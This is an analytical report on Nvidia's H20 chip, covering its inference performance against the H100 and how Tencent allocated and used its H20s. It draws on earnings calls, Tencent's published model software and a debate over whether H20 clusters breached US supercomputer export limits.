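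In tests on three mixture-of-experts models with requests from ByteDance's traffic, the mixed cluster produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens per unit of hardware cost as the better of two existing systems. Those systems could use only one kind of chip at a time, and both did better on H20s than on L40S chips.

In the paper's price comparison, an H800, which has the H100's computing power, cost about 2.9 times as much as an H20. For the same money, H20s provided 3.4 times the memory bandwidth but less than half the computing power. ByteDance could not legally import more H800s by then, so scarcity may have raised their price. Even so, for work limited by memory, the price difference was a much stronger reason to choose H20s than their 19 per cent lead in bandwidth.

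### Why ratings of the H20 differ so much

Describing the H20 as "three-quarters" of an H100 can be consistent with the 15 per cent in the specification table, because the two figures can measure different things. The 15 per cent compares the chips' peak speeds in matrix arithmetic, the kind AI models mostly use. Wccftech reported that the H20 scored 28 per cent below the top H100, or about 72 per cent of its score, on Geekbench 6, a general-purpose benchmark. Geekbench mostly tests tasks such as image processing, which rely on the chip's general-purpose circuits.

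The H20 has 78 active processor blocks, 59 per cent of the 132 in the fastest H100. Each block does only about a quarter as much matrix arithmetic as an H100 block, so the whole chip does 15 per cent as much as the H100.

A mixture of prefill and decode can also put the H20 at about three-quarters of the H100's speed. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this happens when the chip serves one user, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 37-token answer. The percentage rises as the answer gets longer.

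Estimates of China's total computing power depend heavily on the measure used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s by peak operations. By memory bandwidth, they would equal nearly 1.8 million H100s. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the H20 is "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for serving inference.

### Suitable workloads and the case of reinforcement learning

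The H20 suits chat assistants that write long answers, especially with mixture-of-experts models and long conversations. In a conversation with several turns, a server can store the context from earlier messages and process only the new text. Siavashi and colleagues found that prefill with a nearly complete stored context used the H100's processing units about as lightly as decode in their smallest test. This removes much of the H20's disadvantage. The H20 is a poor choice for sorting or summarising large numbers of new documents, where prompts are long and answers short. It is also weak at conventional training, which processes many tokens at once, as prefill does.

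Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do more of their work in decode because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. For a single user, the H20 overtook the H100 when the output reached 12 per cent of the prompt's length, and a reasoning model can far exceed that by generating thousands of tokens in response to a short question.

IFP argued in April 2025 that inference had also become essential to building models. Developers use existing models to generate synthetic data for training new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problems many times, and the developer scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, even though the purpose is training. By this argument, a chip that is slow at conventional training can still speed up a developer's progress.

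The argument is sound, but it doesn't mean the H20 is better than the H100 for reinforcement learning as a whole. No user is waiting for the attempts, so a developer can generate them in very large batches, where the H100's greater computing power matters more. Long attempts partly offset this advantage, because each one builds up a long context that the chip must keep reading. Adjusting the parameters afterwards is ordinary training work, which the H100 does faster, so a developer with both chips would do better to generate the attempts on H20s and adjust the parameters on H100s.

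## What Tencent used its H20s for

On three earnings calls in 2025, Tencent's executives explained how they divided the company's AI chips among its businesses. They mostly used the general term "GPUs", so their remarks may also cover older Nvidia models. Tencent has also published software that names the H20, but this is only indirect evidence of what the chips do every day.

### Spending and priorities

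Tencent's capital spending rose from $3.4 billion in 2023 to $10.7 billion in 2024, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. Almost half of the 2024 total, 36.6 billion of 76.7 billion yuan, came in the last three months. Jiemian News' *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI* attributed that jump largely to GPUs for inference. In March 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on the *TCEHY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* that the company had placed "a bunch of rush orders for GPUs" for inference and its cloud business.

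Fortune (2025) also dated the increase in chip purchases to the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the model's popularity cannot have caused the initial increase, though it may explain why Tencent ordered more in the following weeks.

The spending totals include ordinary servers and data-centre construction, so they give only a loose upper limit on H20 purchases. The analysts' estimates fit within that limit. If Tencent's 230,000 Hopper chips cost about $2.8 billion in 2024, they accounted for roughly a quarter of the year's capital spending.

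| Quarter | Capital spending | What executives said about chips on the results call |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 36.6 billion yuan | "Rush orders for GPUs"; cloud customers receive fewer because Tencent needs them itself |
| January to March 2025 | 27.5 billion yuan | A "pretty strong stockpile"; enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models |
| April to June 2025 | 19.1 billion yuan | Enough chips for training; "many options" for inference |

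On the March call, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, described four uses for the new GPUs. The most immediate was advertising and, to a lesser extent, games. The others were training language models, renting servers to cloud customers, and running consumer AI products. Lau said Tencent had given more GPUs to its own businesses, first for advertising and training and more recently for inference in Yuanbao and Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat. Yuanbao's daily users had grown 20-fold between February and March. Neither man named the H20 in these remarks or gave the share of chips that went to each use.

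Mitchell also said that the higher level of capital spending Tencent reached in late 2024 should be enough for its needs in 2025. He said this in the same quarter in which, according to press reports, Tencent sharply increased its H20 orders. The two accounts are compatible, because that level still meant spending more than $10 billion in 2025. Many of the chips from the first wave were also not yet in use, because Tencent was still installing them as the first quarter ended, according to Mitchell.

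By the next call, in May, the US government had imposed the licence requirement. In Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Lau mentioned "an H20 ban" and ranked the uses of the chips Tencent already had. Advertising and content recommendation came first because they brought immediate returns, and training came second. Renting GPUs to cloud customers had a lower priority while chips were scarce, as KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”* also reported. Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite US Chip Curbs* (2025) gave a similar account of the stockpile.

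Lau expected inference to need the most GPUs. He planned to meet that need with more efficient software, smaller models for simple tasks, and other chips that Tencent could legally obtain. He said training required "higher-end chips", but Tencent could now get good results with a smaller cluster than it had once thought necessary.

If Lau was distinguishing these higher-end chips from the H20, then Tencent kept its H20s mainly for inference and advertising. That would fit the chip's strengths, but he did not say which chip models were in the stockpile. Advertising may gain less from the H20 than chat does. An advertising model predicts which ads a person will click and does not have to generate a long answer, so the H20's advantage in decode may not help much.

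On Tencent's *TCEHY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held in August, Mitchell said cloud revenue was growing faster, partly because customers were renting GPUs and paying to use AI models. Tencent was therefore not keeping all its chips for its own use. *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models* (Li, 2025) presented Lau's remarks on that call as a response to the interruption in H20 supplies, but the remarks it quoted refer only to "chips".

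### Tencent's published software

#### Hunyuan-Large

Tencent tested fine-tuning Hunyuan-Large on H20s, according to the instructions it published with the model (Tencent, 2024). Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model that anyone can download. It has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. Adjusting all the parameters took at least 32 H20s. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, took at least eight.

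A developer needed sixteen H20s or sixteen H800s to run the model at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H20s produced 20.2 tokens per second for one request and 75.5 for four. An 8-bit version ran at almost the same speed on eight H20s, which roughly doubled the output per chip.

These speeds are far below what the hardware allows. Sixteen H20s can read 52 billion 16-bit parameters in about 1.6 milliseconds, which limits one user to roughly 615 tokens per second, thirty times the measured speed. Tencent also noted that its Hunyuan project widely used different serving software, which was over 30 per cent faster and not yet released. The published figures show what outside developers could expect from the first release, but they are little evidence of how fast Yuanbao ran.

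#### HPC-Ops and Hy3

Stronger evidence comes from HPC-Ops, a library of low-level routines that Tencent's Hunyuan team wrote to speed up inference. In July 2026, vLLM, an open-source project for serving language models, described adding two of these routines to its software. Both routines work only on Hopper chips and give their best results on the H20.

One routine speeds up attention during decode. A server usually handles short and long conversations in the same batch. With a fixed division of work, the circuits assigned to the short ones finish early and sit idle. HPC-Ops cuts every stored context into pieces of 64 tokens and spreads them evenly over the chip. In the most uneven test, with one context of 128,000 tokens and 31 of 4,000, this made decode attention 2.95 times as fast as a fixed division. The other routine combines the many small steps of a mixture-of-experts layer so that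 the chip accesses memory less often.

The tests on eight H20s used Hy3, a newer Tencent model that uses 21 billion of its 295 billion parameters for each token. With 64 requests at once, HPC-Ops cut the time per output token from 31.1 to 21.9 milliseconds. A single request ran at about 129 tokens per second. Prefill remained slow even with HPC-Ops. For sixteen prompts of about 8,000 tokens each, the first token took 5.9 seconds.

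According to vLLM, Tencent uses HPC-Ops to serve its Hunyuan models at large scale. The routines run only on Hopper chips, so Tencent must be serving at least some Hunyuan traffic on them. Most of these chips are probably H20s, given what the export rules allowed Tencent to buy. Its engineers also had little reason to tune software so closely for a chip they seldom used. But vLLM did not identify the chips behind Yuanbao, Weixin or any other live service, and Tencent's use of HPC-Ops doesn't show how many H20s it has at work.

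vLLM's *Hy3 Usage Guide* is weaker evidence. For the 16-bit version of Hy3, it recommends eight chips with large memories, such as the H200, several AMD chips or the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with 141 GB. Eight H100s with 80 GB each cannot hold both the model and its users' contexts. But vLLM wrote this advice for anyone who downloads Hy3, so it is not evidence that Tencent owns H20-3es.

### The claim that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s

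Fine-tuning a model on 32 chips is a much smaller job than training it from scratch. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued that Tencent had also trained the model from scratch on H20s, and presented this as proof that better software could overcome US limits on hardware. Their main evidence was the published instructions, which they read as explicitly stating that Tencent had trained the model on H20s. In the surviving copy of the instructions, however, the words "Tested on H20" introduce the hardware requirements for fine-tuning.

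Gupta and colleagues also looked for clues in the code. The training script uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, and the BF16 number format, which Nvidia introduced for training with the A100's generation. It also lets chips in different servers exchange data directly, which Nvidia reserves for its data-centre products. These clues rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards, but they fit an A100 or H800 as well as an H20. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that they could not narrow it down further from the code alone.

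The script may not be the one Tencent used for the original training. Tencent described its released scripts as a way for outside researchers to fine-tune the model with common open-source tools. A company can train a model with its own software and publish a simpler script for others.

Tencent also had other chips that could train large models. Gupta and colleagues themselves found that it had reported using A100s for an image model released in May 2024. According to a footnote in the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), Tencent began training an earlier trillion-parameter model in November 2023, about three months before Nvidia shipped the first H20s. Tencent must therefore have started training that larger model on other chips, which it could also have used for Hunyuan-Large.

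There is good evidence that Tencent fine-tuned Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but not that it used them for the model's main training. It could have used them for part or all of that training, and it had received many H20s by late 2024 if analysts' estimates are right.

Gupta and colleagues also wrote that Tencent Cloud did not rent out H20s in late 2024, which would fit Lau's account of keeping GPUs for internal needs. However, Tencent Cloud is not on their list of the cloud services they reviewed.

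### The supercomputer argument

In April 2025, IFP argued that if Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, it had very likely connected enough of them to form a supercomputer, a use that US rules barred for chips exported to China. As evidence of the training, IFP cited the published instructions and what it called an independent analysis, apparently the work of Gupta and colleagues. That analysis relies on the same instructions, so it adds little support.

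IFP first calculated how many H20s would reach the rule's limit of 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision:

200,000 TFLOPS ÷ 74 TFLOPS per chip = about 2,700 chips

IFP then estimated how long 2,700 H20s would need to train Hunyuan-Large. It calculated that training took 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which agrees with the formula in *Hunyuan-Large* for 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion tokens. No training run reaches the full speed of its chips, so IFP assumed 40 to 90 per cent of the H20's BF16 speed and estimated four to nine months, probably closer to nine.

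DeepSeek had trained V3, a model IFP considered similar in size, in less than two months. IFP thought Tencent was unlikely to have accepted a much longer training run, and concluded that the company had used more than 2,700 chips. Tencent would have needed about 11,400 H20s to finish in two months at 40 per cent of full speed.

#### How many chips reach the limit

The figure of 74 TFLOPS is questionable because it is the H20's speed in TF32, a format Nvidia designed to speed up 32-bit work by calculating with fewer digits. The rule refers to "single-precision (32-bit) petaflops", which normally means FP32, the standard 32-bit format. IFP also gave the chip's FP32 speed, which is 44 TFLOPS. Using that figure instead would change both the number of chips Tencent could connect and the time they would need.

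| H20 speed used for the limit | Chips at 200 petaflops | Training time at 90% of full speed | Training time at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 TFLOPS (TF32) | 2,703 | 113 days | 253 days |
| 44 TFLOPS (FP32) | 4,545 | 67 days | 151 days |

IFP's main text gives four to nine months, in line with the first row, while a footnote gives 67 to 151 days, which matches the second row exactly. IFP appears to have used the FP32 figure for the footnote and the TF32 figure everywhere else.

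The difference matters because Tencent had only about nine months between the first H20 shipments in February 2024 and the release of Hunyuan-Large that November. Under the TF32 figure, a 253-day run would have had to start almost as soon as the first chips arrived, so Tencent probably could not have trained the model on H20s alone without crossing the limit. Under the FP32 figure, it could have stayed below the limit and finished in five months.

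IFP's estimate of the space is more reliable. It calculated that 2,703 H20s in standard racks would take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. At the same density, 4,545 chips would take up about 25,700 cubic feet, well under the rule's limit of 41,600.

#### The size of the orders

IFP's other evidence was the $16 billion in orders. To keep every cluster below 2,700 chips, the buyers would have had to spread 1.33 million H20s over at least 494 clusters, or about 290 using the FP32 figure. IFP considered this implausible because large, closely connected clusters are more efficient.

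That reasoning is strong for training but weaker for inference, which Lau expected to use most of Tencent's GPUs. Ant Group's sets of eight and sixteen H20s, for example, can each work independently. A hall full of such sets could exceed 200 petaflops in total, but it is less clear that it would count as one supercomputer, because a note to the rule describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled compute cores connected in parallel".

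#### A risk or a violation

After Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement, IFP added a note to its article saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions, as IFP had argued. Nvidia's filing described only a risk that the chips might be used in supercomputers. A government can require licences because of such a risk without finding that anyone has broken the rules. The requirement therefore shows that officials shared IFP's concern, but not that they had reached its conclusion about Tencent.

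Even if Tencent had built a barred cluster, Nvidia would have broken the rule only if it knew of the intended use or was aware that it was highly probable. IFP argued that the size of the orders was a warning sign that obliged Nvidia to question its customers before shipping.

### Tencent's chip supply after the H20

H20 sales became possible again in the summer of 2025. On 12 August, Qianer Liu (2025) reported in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* that China's internet regulator had ordered Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and others to suspend their purchases of Nvidia chips. The next day, Lau told analysts that Tencent had no definitive answer on whether it could import US chips and was waiting for the outcome of talks between the US and Chinese governments. Tencent had not changed its spending target for the year.

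The alternatives Lau had listed in May included chips available in China and ASICs, chips designed for a narrow range of tasks. He suggested ASICs for inference with smaller models. He did not name a supplier or say how many of these chips Tencent had.

The roughly 10,000 H200s that Tencent received in 2026 can do about as much arithmetic as 67,000 H20s. That is less than a third of what Tencent's estimated Hopper purchases in 2024 would provide if all of those chips were H20s. The H200 is much faster than the H20 at training, so Tencent could use the new chips to train models and leave more of its H20s for inference.

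Demand for inference has continued to grow. Tencent (2026) reported in August that Hy3 had ranked among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Because anyone can download Hy3, other companies' chips may handle part of that traffic. Tencent had also begun a small test of Xiaowei, an AI agent inside Weixin. Xiaowei runs on a model Tencent customised partly to make inference more efficient.
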